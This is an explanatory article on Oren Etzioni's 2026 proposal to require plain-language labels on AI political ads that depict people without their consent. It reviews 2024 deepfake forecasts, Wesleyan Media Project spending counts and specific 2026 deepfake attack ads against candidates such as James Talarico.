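# Oren Etzioni's proposed rule for AI political ads

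## What did Oren Etzioni propose in October 2026?

Oren Etzioni is a University of Washington computer scientist and the founder of TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that built software for detecting faked political images, audio and video. On 25 October 2026, nine days before the US midterm elections, he proposed a rule that a political ad made with artificial intelligence must carry a plain-language label to air if the person shown did not agree to the depiction.

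Etzioni (2026) published the proposal in *$137M spent on AI-generated midterm ads*, a column in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. He wrote that the AI political ads he had predicted had arrived, and that they came from American campaigns rather than foreign operatives. The headline also includes the claim that most voters cannot spot the fakes. The $137 million in the headline is an estimate by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Solender (2026) had reported the estimate six days earlier in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*.

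An AI political ad is a paid political ad with pictures, video or sound made or altered, wholly or partly, using generative AI, which is software that produces new images, speech or footage on request. It need not contain a deepfake, which is a realistic AI-made video, image or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. For example, an ad that puts a campaign slogan over an AI-generated stormy skyline is an AI political ad even if it contains no deepfake.

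### The election and the sponsors

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted for every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governorships.

A candidate ad is a political ad that the candidate's own campaign pays for, and any other political ad is an outside-group ad. Sponsors of outside-group ads include party committees, which parties run to win particular sets of offices, and political action committees (PACs), which collect money from donors and spend it to elect or defeat candidates. The distinction matters for a rule about what may air because US broadcast law treats candidate ads differently from other political ads.

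Outside groups often targeted James Talarico, a Texas state representative running for the US Senate as a Democrat. The National Republican Senatorial Committee made deepfakes in which he and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, recite comments they had written, according to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026). Citizens for Sanity, a Republican PAC, paid six figures for an ad campaign in which a fake Talarico, wearing a dress, sings a 15-second parody of "Favorite Things", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Neither sponsor is a candidate's campaign, so Etzioni's phrase "American campaigns" leaves out some of the year's most prominent examples unless it also covers party committees and PACs.

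### Why the claims matter to the rule

If the second claim were wrong and most of the fakes came from abroad, a labelling duty would reach very few of them, because an operative who hides from American authorities has no reason to comply with their rules. A domestic sponsor buys its airtime openly, so a station or a regulator knows whom to contact. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that all three countries were using AI tools in disinformation efforts before the vote, and a rule about paid ads would do little about that.

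The claim about voters matters because a label is useful only where viewers would otherwise take the fake for real. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, an Associated Press report, noted that some of the AI attack ads were more obviously fake than others. A fake video of a Senate candidate singing in a dress probably fools fewer people than one of a candidate reading a statement to the camera, so the case for labeling it is weaker.

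Many of the ads do not mention AI. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) attribute this to a patchwork of state laws. Etzioni's rule would replace that patchwork with a single test, at least for ads that depict people against their will.

### The rule, part by part

Etzioni's proposal is a consent rule because it applies when the person shown in the ad has not agreed. Lawmakers can also write a technology rule, which applies whenever the sponsor used AI to make the ad, or a deception rule, which applies when the ad would mislead a reasonable viewer or the sponsor meant it to.

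The three rules can lead to different results for the same ad. Suppose a candidate who speaks no Spanish uses software to produce a Spanish version of her stump speech, in her own voice and with her lips matched to the new words. Under a technology rule, she must label the ad. Under Etzioni's rule, she has no obligation, because she agreed to her own depiction. Under a deception rule, the result depends on whether viewers would think she speaks Spanish and whether a court thinks that matters.

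In attack ads the trigger is nearly always present. The Washington Examiner reported that sponsors have used AI almost exclusively against opponents, often to show them saying or doing something embarrassing, and hardly anyone agrees to that. So in practice the rule comes close to requiring a label on every AI depiction of an opponent, while exempting candidates who depict themselves and allies who consent. One advantage of this approach is that a regulator can check whether the sponsor has the person's consent, but would have to guess what viewers think to decide whether an ad misleads.

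Taken literally, "the person shown didn't agree" also covers many ads made without AI, such as those that show unflattering real footage of an opponent. Etzioni's subject is AI-generated ads, so the sensible reading is that the duty arises when AI made or altered the depiction and the person depicted did not agree to it. A law based on the rule would have to state the AI condition explicitly.

The sponsor must then include a label, a notice in the ad itself that someone made or altered what viewers see or hear. (American laws often call this a disclaimer or a disclosure.) Etzioni wants the label in plain language, which excludes jargon such as "synthetic media", but viewers can still learn quite different things depending on which plain words the sponsor uses.

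The picture at the top of his column, which combines four frames from AI-generated ads, illustrates this. In one, someone has circled the words "AI Generated" beside Talarico. In another, Mike Mazzei, an Oklahoma Republican, hugs Hillary Clinton under the caption "Clinton Lover". The other two show Peggy Flanagan, the lieutenant governor of Minnesota, in front of a pile of cash, and Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, walking with Kathy Hochul, the state's governor. If the words "AI Generated" were on the Mazzei frame, viewers would learn how the sponsor made the picture, but not whether the two ever hugged or whether Mazzei agreed to the picture. A label reading "Mike Mazzei did not agree to this" would be just as plain and would more closely match the trigger of a consent rule.

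If the sponsor declines to label the ad, the ad does not air. The rule is milder than a ban because a sponsor may show any fake, of anyone, as long as it labels the fake. But keeping an ad off the air requires somebody with the power to refuse it, and "air" refers to broadcasting, while a good deal of political advertising now runs online.

As worded, the rule could be used as a federal or state statute, part of an advertising platform's terms, or a voluntary code for broadcasters. A statute can bind every sponsor in its territory, but a court might not rule until after the election. A platform can reject an ad before anyone sees it, but only on its own service. A voluntary code binds only the broadcasters that sign it.

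Etzioni may have legislation in mind. Two weeks before the column on political ads, Etzioni (2026), in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, described a debate in which he and Tegmark, a professor at MIT, agreed that corporate self-regulation of AI will not work. This is weak evidence, because they were discussing the risks of AI in general and not campaign advertising. Still, it would be odd for someone with that opinion to leave the labelling of attack ads entirely to the companies that sell the airtime.

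### How a campaign makes a deepfake

Politicians are easy to deepfake because hours of their speeches, interviews and debates are public. The maker of a deepfake first collects some of these recordings and picks out parts where the face is well lit and the voice is clear.

The voice usually comes from a cloning program. The maker gives the program a sample of the politician's recorded speech, and the program builds a model of the pitch, accent and rhythm. The maker then types a script, and the program reads it aloud in the politician's voice.

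The maker can produce the picture in two ways. Lip-syncing software keeps a real clip and redraws the mouth and jaw to fit the new soundtrack, so the room, clothes and gestures stay genuine. A video generator needs only a photograph and a written description of the scene to produce footage of an event that never took place, such as a hug or a song. Newer generators can produce the sound along with the picture. Their clips tend to be short, so an editor generates several, discards those with a malformed hand or face, and joins the rest with captions, music and the notice of who paid.

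The fabricated part of a deepfake can be quite small. In the party committee's videos of Schumer and Talarico, the words came from the men's own written comments, and software generated only the performance. The videos are still deepfakes because neither man spoke the lines on camera.

None of this needs a film crew. As early as December 2023, Fortune (2023) described AI tools that could produce convincing fakes in seconds. That is the time it takes to generate a clip, but a finished ad takes longer because people still have to write the script, sort through the failed attempts and get the result approved.

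Etzioni told GeekWire in early 2026 that deepfake technology had become much cheaper and easier to deploy since the 2024 elections. Bonn (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads*, likewise described the midterm ads as cheaper and harder for voters to spot. The six-figure sum that Citizens for Sanity paid covered a whole ad campaign, so it doesn't show what a single clip costs.

Cheap production also increases the number of ads. Greenwood (2026), in *The AI Election Ad Surge*, an article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, observed that campaigns were producing more versions of their ads, for more kinds of screen, and faster than ever. This makes a labelling rule harder to apply in practice, because each version needs its own label and whoever enforces the rule has to look at all of them.

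### Etzioni and TrueMedia.org

Etzioni has built AI systems since the late 1980s. At the University of Washington, where he is now professor emeritus, he helped pioneer meta-search (sending one query to several search engines and merging the results), online comparison shopping, and programs that extract facts from ordinary text. He was the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute, from 2013 until late 2022, according to his official Allen School biography, *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*. He has also founded several companies, including Farecast, which Microsoft bought.

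He still has a stake in the industry. He is a venture partner at the investment firm Madrona and technical director of the AI2 Incubator, which he founded, and he co-founded Vercept, a startup that makes AI agents. His rule is consistent with this background because it does not restrict the technology itself. It would allow an entirely synthetic ad to run without a label, as long as the people in it agreed.

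For most of his career, Etzioni was optimistic about AI. The New York Times' *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes* traces the change to 2019, when he became one of the first researchers to warn that a new kind of AI would speed up the spread of disinformation online. By mid-2023 he feared deepfakes would swing a major election, and at the end of that year he told a reporter he was "completely terrified". He founded TrueMedia.org in January 2024.

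TrueMedia.org released its tools in early April 2024, seven months before that year's presidential election. They used AI to estimate whether an image, recording or video was genuine, and were intended for journalists and fact-checkers. The tools were free, but users needed the nonprofit's approval, according to Best of AI's *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes* (2024), a digest of the Times article. In September, Etzioni demonstrated the detector to startup founders in Seattle, an event that Price (2024) wrote up for the university in *Start Something with Oren Etzioni*. In October, he discussed it on stage with Tom Standage, deputy editor of *The Economist*, at a summit that Madrona hosted. Etzioni ran the organisation for more than a year.

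The tool's design meant that ordinary voters got its results second-hand. Somebody had to suspect a video, run it through the detector and publish the answer, and by then many people might have seen the video and moved on. Etzioni did not expect software to be enough on its own. In a 2024 podcast interview that GeekWire reported, he said the "first, second and third defense" had to be media literacy and healthy scepticism from viewers.

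The rule Etzioni proposed in October 2026 shifts the burden from voters to the ad's sponsor, which knows whether it used AI and whether it has the subject's permission. Telling voters to look harder is a weak defence if most of them cannot spot the fakes. The label also reaches viewers at the same time as the ad, which a fact-check seldom does. Detection would keep a smaller role, for cases where a sponsor uses AI, omits the label and insists that the footage is real.

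## Did the fakes he predicted arrive, and from whom?

Etzioni made his main forecasts between December 2023 and October 2024, mostly about the November 2024 presidential election. In an interview Fortune published at the end of 2023, he called himself "completely terrified" and said he expected "a tsunami of misinformation". He said voters might see fake footage of President Joe Biden being rushed to a hospital, a candidate saying things they never said, a run on the banks, or bombings that never happened. He admitted he could not prove any of this and said he hoped to be wrong.

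Etzioni worried about timing as much as volume. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Is It AI?* (2024), a podcast interview from the month before the vote, he described his obsession with a fake released in the last 24 or 48 hours that tips a close election. He had in mind Slovakia, where a fake recording spread two days before the 2023 election. In it, the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote, and fact-checkers had little time to respond. The party lost, and Etzioni called the recording arguably one of the key factors, according to the transcript in Madrona's *Fakes, Deepfakes, and the search for True* (2024), but he left open whether it decided the result.

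In ZDNET's *More political deepfakes exist than you think, according to this AI expert*, an interview from June 2024, he also offered to bet $1,000 at even odds that the public would see "an unprecedented set" of deepfakes by November. He advised the reporter not to take the bet, because he had more information. He agreed that few deepfakes were circulating publicly at the time, but said his organisation was already seeing trial runs.

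Etzioni expected the fakes to come from many sources. His nonprofit wrote in *Announcing TrueMedia.org* (2024) that well-funded states had spread disinformation in the past, and that cheap AI now made "disinformation terrorism" possible. In a February 2024 PBS interview, *The potentially dangerous implications of an AI tool creating extremely realistic video*, he told Brangham and Cuevas that "practically anybody" could now do what state actors used to do. He added that U.S. state laws against deepfakes would not solve the problem, because foreign adversaries could make deepfakes too.

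Etzioni rarely named American campaigns as a likely source of fakes. At Madrona's summit, he said his nonprofit was nonpartisan because he didn't think either side wanted to win "based on fakes, based on duping the public". That assumption proved largely wrong in 2026. He came closest to foreseeing the midterm ads in the Center for Humane Technology interview, where he cited political ads that confuse people as one reason for legislation.

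Alexandra Lindsay and Greg Dale, two technologists who had worked on hundreds of campaigns, answered him in early 2024 in *5 Predictions About How AI Will (and Won't) Affect the 2024 U.S. Election*, an article for The Information. They wrote that the "AI election apocalypse" was unlikely that year. They expected fake audio to cause more trouble than fake video, because it was easier to make and phone companies could not screen illegal political calls in real time. They also expected AI political ads to stay marginal, because they thought Congress and the Federal Election Commission would restrict or label them before the vote. Neither did so, and two years later the fakes turned up in ads.

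### The New Hampshire robocall

Lindsay and Dale's warning about audio came true within weeks. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recording, in a cloned version of Biden's voice. It told them to save their votes for November. (Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.)

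Michigan Public (2024) reported that an American, a Democratic political consultant, had commissioned the call and said he did it to raise alarms about AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters and phone networks, fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire grand jury indicted him, but a trial jury acquitted him in June 2025. *Deepest Fakes* (2026), a law review article, cites a news report that Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

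The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes the call's impact as limited. Biden won the primary easily, even though his supporters had to write in his name. Etzioni's proposed rule would not have caught the call, because the call was not an ad that a station could refuse to air, and its maker did not identify himself to the people who answered.

### Why 2024 fell short of the forecast

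A month before the vote, Etzioni said at Madrona's summit that it was fair to observe that no tsunami of fakes had emerged. In January 2025, when he was closing his detection service, he acknowledged in GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open-source its AI deepfake detector* that he had been wrong. There had been plenty of deepfakes, he said, "but not quite at the level that we expected".

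Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar view by examining individual cases. Their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, covers every case in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to make political content in the 2024 elections worldwide. For each case, they identified what the maker had used AI for and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. According to the summary that the security writer Schneier quoted on his blog, half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive content was cheap to replicate without AI.

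The New Hampshire robocall was one of their examples. A human mimic could have recorded the same lines, so cloning software made the consultant's task easier but didn't let him do anything new. Most deceivers didn't use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American educational nonprofit, in which cheap fakes (misleading media made without AI) appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* likewise found that many of the viral items it examined were deceptively edited real footage.

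The study has two weaknesses. WIRED's database could include only cases that somebody noticed, and a count of cases gives a clip with a hundred viewers the same weight as one with ten million. Etzioni raised both problems at the summit. He said he had seen many deepfakes with millions of views that his American audience had never come across, because they were in Russian or Persian, or circulated on the messaging service Telegram. His own sample was also skewed, since people mostly submit a video to a detector when they already suspect it.

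He also argued that a fake can do harm without fooling anyone. Elon Musk had shared a fake video of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, without noting that it was a parody, and it drew tens of millions of views. Etzioni thought some viewers were confused, but he worried more about the effect on her "brand". This is a plausible account of how attack ads work, but it raises a problem for his later proposal. If a video damages a candidate even among people who know it is fake, a label telling them so leaves much of the damage in place.

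Sceptics had given a more general reason to expect little from AI. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, an essay in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argued that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". Getting a million people to watch a false video is much harder than making one. One reader objected that AI not only cuts costs but can also tailor a message to each recipient and keep up a conversation. Lindsay and Dale had already answered that point by arguing that few voters are open to persuasion and that campaigns rarely have the personal details such tailoring would need.

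AI tools were also not yet reliable or mature enough for campaigns to use, according to Who Targets Me's *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?* The American Prospect wrote that viewers could still spot many fakes by signs such as extra fingers, and that campaign operatives feared a public backlash if they used AI.

The alarm may also have helped limit the fakes. Election officials, platforms and AI developers spent 2024 preparing for an attack, wireless carriers checked the identity of political texters, and the penalties for the robocall gave imitators a reason to hesitate. This explanation is hard to test. It also can't explain much about paid ads, since Congress and the Federal Election Commission never adopted the rules that Lindsay and Dale had counted on to restrain them.

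There is little evidence about how the fakes affected elections. Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election?* (2024) quoted a report by the researcher Sam Stockwell, who found malicious uses of AI in most major elections that year but a lack of evidence that it measurably affected any result. David Evan Harris, who studies AI misinformation at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the full story might never be known unless governments forced the platforms to cooperate.

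One kind of harm in 2024 came from calling genuine evidence fake. PolitiFact recorded that Donald Trump falsely claimed that a video montage of his gaffes and a crowd of Harris supporters were AI-generated. Politicians can escape blame this way, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend.

### Foreign operations in 2024

Before the election, many experts focused on foreign threats. Tuquero (2023) interviewed several of them for *How generative AI could help foreign adversaries influence U.S. elections*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution estimated that a few people might now do work that once took a team of 40. Meta had just removed 4,789 accounts based in China whose operators posed as Americans. The experts mainly expected AI to make text easier to produce, improve translation and make fake people more believable, which is less dramatic than a forged bank run.

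Foreign governments did try to spread fakes. *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* (Thomas, 2024) gave Russia's Doppelganger and China's Spamouflage as the standard examples of state campaigns, and noted that the US Justice Department had traced both. Doppelganger copied the websites of real news organisations, while Spamouflage ran networks of fake social media accounts. An Iranian group used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the election until OpenAI closed its accounts in August 2024.

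Late in October, a video spread that appeared to show someone tearing up ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Local officials exposed it as fake within hours, and US agencies blamed Russians. The timing was close to what Etzioni had feared, but the video appears to have been staged rather than deepfaked.

### Who made the fakes of 2026?

There is good evidence for the American half of Etzioni's 2026 claim. Republican campaigns or Republican-aligned PACs produced more than 80 percent of the AI political ads, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) put Republican groups' share at about 80 percent as of mid-October. The two figures probably come from the same count, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

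The words "rather than foreign operatives" are harder to defend, because a count of political ads would miss most foreign activity. US law bars foreign nationals from buying election ads, and most political ads must state who paid for them, so the count would include almost no foreign ads however active foreign operatives were. The exceptions are ads from buyers who pose as Americans, as Russian operatives did when they bought Facebook and Instagram ads around the 2016 election. Most foreign operations post material on social media for free, and an ad count doesn't include those posts.

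Foreign operatives were also active in 2026, as Drozdiak's report on Russia, China and Iran showed. Etzioni's contrast is therefore accurate for paid ads but misleading for political fakes in general. Nobody has measured which group's fakes reached more voters.

A lack of further reports would not prove that there were no more fakes, because fewer people are now paid to look for them. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, closed the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation, and made deep cuts to the intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence on elections. Platforms also cut back. The first rollback listed in Indicator's *2025*, a review of that year, is the announcement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company would end its fact-checking programme.

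Discovery also takes time. Tom Standage of *The Economist* reminded Etzioni at the 2024 summit that the extent of the strange activity on social media in 2016 emerged only in 2017. By that standard, it is too early to judge foreign activity in the 2026 midterms. Domestic ads are much easier to find because the sponsor's name is usually on the screen, and this alone would make the fakes of 2026 look more American than they were. This doesn't mean a large foreign campaign went undetected, but Washington's silence is weaker evidence against one than it was in 2024.

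### How the forecast held up

Etzioni would probably have won his $1,000 bet. Generative AI was barely available to the public at the previous presidential election, so almost any number of deepfakes in 2024 would have counted as "unprecedented". The bet also set no threshold and named no judge, so winning it would be poor evidence of foresight. His forecast of a "tsunami" was bolder, and by his own account it did not come true.

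Of the fakes Etzioni described in 2023, only the video of a candidate saying things he or she never said became common, and it came one election cycle late, in the 2026 midterm ads. The faked hospital emergency, bank run and bombings apparently never came, at least not in a form that disrupted an American election. Those fakes require the forger to stay hidden, while the sponsors of the 2026 ads identified themselves.

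The sceptics' argument about distribution helps explain why campaigns succeeded where anonymous forgers had not. A campaign can pay for an audience instead of hoping that its video spreads. By 2026 the tools had also improved, and many sponsors no longer feared a backlash. The later fakes were more like the robocall, which a political professional commissioned, than the Slovak recording.

There is little sign so far that the fakes changed the result. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans, whose side had made most of the ads, lost heavily up and down the ballot. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. His win doesn't show that the ads had no effect, since a strong national swing to the Democrats could have hidden a small loss of votes.

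## How many AI political ads ran in 2026, and what did they show?

Nearly every figure for AI political ads in 2026 comes from a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which is run by political scientists at three American colleges. In May, the project began publishing totals for ads that sponsors had generated or enhanced with AI.

On 28 May the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) reported 33 such ads and $19.7 million in spending on them. Twenty had first run since the beginning of April. By 4 September the count was 164 ads and just under $80 million, according to the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The October update covered 220 ads in 34 states and produced the $137 million in Etzioni's headline (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated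 ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) put the total after the election at about $187 million, crediting Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute.

| Count as of | Ads | Spending | Mean per ad | Republican share of ads / spending | No AI label, share of ads / spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7m | $600,000 | 70% / – | 52% / – |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80m | $490,000 | 80% / 83% | 69% / 78% |
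| 11 October | 220 | over $137m | $620,000 | 81% / 88% | 73% / – |

The project identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads for the whole 2024 cycle, so the final 2026 total is more than 3,700 times as large. The 2024 figure is less reliable, because the project called its AI count a new line of analysis in May 2026, which suggests that it had not searched as hard two years earlier. But even if it missed 99 percent of the money in 2024, spending grew at least 37-fold.

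### How the project counts

The researchers find AI ads by following news reports and searching for ads that carry an AI disclaimer. Their coders, who already watch political ads, also flag any that look AI-made for the team to confirm. AdImpact, a company that tracks political ad spending, supplies an estimated cost for each ad. The count covers broadcast television, digital ads and connected TV (programmes streamed to a television set).

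The project says its total is an undercount, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and good AI footage is hard to recognise. Michael Franz, one of its directors, said the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. His example of an obvious one was an ad in the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Few ads get as much scrutiny as The Texas Tribune (2026) gave one showing Wesley Hunt, a Republican Senate candidate, at a polling place. The Tribune used detection software, which it called less than fully reliable, and looked for visual clues such as blurred signs and an oddly folded flag.

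The count probably misses some kinds of AI ads more than others. Journalists write about outrageous attack ads, and a disclaimer search finds only ads with disclaimers. Both could easily miss an unlabelled ad with an AI-generated sunset behind a smiling candidate. So the count probably overstates the share of AI ads that are attacks and the share that carry a label.

The count also includes more than deepfakes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, noted that the AI in these ads ranges from a stock shot of a handshake to the likeness of a candidate. The project's totals don't separate out ads that depict someone without consent, so $137 million is an upper limit on the known spending that Etzioni's rule would have affected, and the real figure could be much lower.

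### What the dollars measure

Most of the money went to showing the ads rather than making them. As a rough guide, a federal filing from September lists $80,000 for media and $12,187.50 for media production, both to oppose Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). Production was about 13 percent of the total. The filing doesn't name the ad, so it may not refer to the AI video attacking El-Sayed that EconoTimes describes alongside it.

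The mean of roughly $620,000 per ad probably overstates spending on a typical ad, because a few very expensive ads can raise the mean considerably. The ad in which Mike Mazzei hugs Hillary Clinton, for example, received a little over $200,000 of television time. Spending also accelerated. Between the September and October counts, the project added 56 ads and about $57 million, or around $1 million per added ad, though some of that money must have gone to ads already on the list. The final count added roughly another $50 million.

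The sum is a small share of all political advertising. Wilkins (2026), in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop*, mistakenly put the share at nearly a quarter by dividing the October figure for AI ads by $565 million, a total for House and Senate campaigns that the Wesleyan researchers had published in March.

AI ads' share of spending is much lower when measured against better totals. In late May, they accounted for about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion that sponsors had spent on congressional and governors' races. Total spending through 9 August was almost $3 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*. In its October releases, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) reported nearly $500 million more for Senate races between 8 and 27 September, and $463 million in the two weeks after that.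 These add up to about $3.9 billion, without any House or governors' ads since early August. Etzioni was right that AI ads had arrived, but ads identified as AI made up at most about 3.5 percent of spending by 11 October.

### Why most of the sponsors were Republican

In October, Republican candidates and groups paid for 81 percent of the ads, Democratic ones for 12 percent, and independents and groups advertising on issues for the rest. Republicans accounted for 88 percent of the spending, or about $120 million, as Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) also calculated. That is an average of about $680,000 for each Republican ad and $390,000 for each of the others.

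The spending gap widened as the election approached. Republican sponsors had spent about $66 million by early September and $120 million by mid-October, and they accounted for roughly 95 percent of all spending between those dates. According to Deck's item on the final count, 90 percent of the *ads* came from Republican-affiliated groups, which is hard to reconcile with the October figures. For that to be true, sponsors would have had to release at least 200 new ads in about three weeks, nearly all of them Republican. The 90 percent is more likely the Republican share of spending, which would fit the trend.

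Republicans had more money for ads of every kind, but that explains only a little of their 88 percent share. In Senate races, they had 58 percent of the ad spending in the two weeks to 11 October.

Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI, partly because President Trump has championed the industry. Republicans are less hostile to AI than the country as a whole, but more of them still call it mostly bad (27 percent) than mostly good (22 percent), according to a poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. The Trump administration's own use of AI may matter more. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said its regular use of AI imagery had a normalising effect, according to Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and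 positions*.

Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, but also saw an opportunity in voters' dislike of AI fakes. In a September survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to fake a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. James Talarico made that objection part of his Senate campaign in Texas. One television spot shows him walking through a dim warehouse lined with screens playing the AI attacks on him. He says he doesn't need AI because the truth about his opponent is bad enough. Another of his videos carries the label "Made by humans, not AI", which no law required.

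Some Democrats still used AI. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) lists an ad by Harry Dunn, a House candidate in Maryland, that briefly shows AI-generated men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (a pro-Israel lobby) tossing golden basketballs. It also reports that Jasmine Crockett, who ran against Talarico for the Democratic nomination, used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads. Her campaign would not directly answer Texas reporters' questions about it. Andrew Cuomo, running for mayor of New York as an independent in 2025, appeared in his own ad as a subway conductor, a stockbroker and a window washer. None of these ads shows an opponent saying something they never said, but Crockett's is still deceptive because a larger crowd suggests that she has more support.

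### How many ads had labels

The share of ads without an AI label rose from 52 percent in May to 69 percent in September and 73 percent in October. In May the project's coders had only just begun work, so the first count relied heavily on news reports and on a search for disclaimers, which is designed to find labelled ads. As the coders watched more ads, they would have found more unlabelled ones even if sponsors had not changed their behavior. Sponsors may also have become less candid.

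In the September figures, ads without an AI label made up 69 percent of the list but 78 percent of the spending. Spending averaged about $550,000 per unlabelled ad and about $345,000 per labelled one.

### Real posts read by a fake

The best-known ads differ in how much their sponsors made up. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) made up the least in its online ad against Talarico, released on 11 March. The ad was the latest of several in which the committee turned Democrats' online comments into video, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). For most of its 85 seconds, a lifelike deepfake of Talarico faces the camera and reads from his old posts about race, religion and transgender people, most of them from 2021. A narrator introduces this as a "dramatic reading".

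Most of the words are Talarico's own, but the transcript that the NRSC published also has the fake Talarico adding "So true, so true" after a post about radicalized white men and "Should have been a preacher" after another. Dale pointed out for CNN, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, that there is no evidence he ever made these remarks. They matter because they set the tone, making him appear to admire himself today for what he wrote five years ago.

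The ad's label, "AI GENERATED", appeared in a bottom corner for about three seconds, shrank and faded while the fake Talarico spoke, and came back slightly larger for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at Berkeley, told Dale that he hadn't noticed it on first viewing. A person familiar with the committee's thinking defended the ad, saying that the words were real and the committee had only visualised them, within legal and ethical limits. That is a fair defence of the posts, but it doesn't cover the asides, and the same person had no comment on those.

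### Invented speech

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, went further in September with an ad called "King James". A fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a sermon that begins "In the beginning, God was nonbinary." He then says that God created six genders, that Jesus was a "radical feminist", and that he himself is "a Christian who hates Christianity". This is a candidate ad, and Paxton appears at the end to say he approved it.

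The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) traced several lines in the sermon to things Talarico had said, including that God is nonbinary. He later said he meant that God transcends gender. Paxton's campaign cut the context, changed some of the wording and joined the pieces into one speech. Tech Times UK reported that FactCheck.org likewise found that an AI-heavy Paxton ad took remarks out of context and included phrases Talarico had not said. This mixture makes the ad harder to answer than a pure invention, because Talarico can't say that he never said any of it.

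Paxton's campaign did not respond when The Advocate asked why it had not used genuine footage. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes without the fake footage (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026).

The campaign released the ad to coincide with the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, the San Antonio Current reported, and news outlets across the country covered it. Between 8 and 27 September, sponsors spent more than $112 million on ads in the Texas race, and outside groups paid for 82.5 percent. Paxton spent almost nothing apart from about $800,000 that he coordinated with his party, so he can have spent little of his own money showing the ad at first. Spending totals can easily miss the reach of an ad like this, since much of its audience saw it without anyone paying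 to show it to them.

In New York, an ad from the Republican side showed Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, walking with Zohran Mamdani and telling him "don't say affordable". Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reports that the walk never happened, Hochul never said those words, and the ad carried no label. State Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by the Republican campaign for governor, possibly the same one, for lacking the required notice. The Republican candidate called that ad satire.

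### Invented scenes

Other sponsors made their accusations through images. Make Oklahoma Great Again, a PAC, paid for the ad against Mazzei, a Republican candidate for governor of Oklahoma. The ad shows him embracing Clinton while an AI-generated Donald Trump pouts to one side, and a voice calls Mazzei "Clinton lover, Trump hater". The PAC ran it on television across the state without an AI label.

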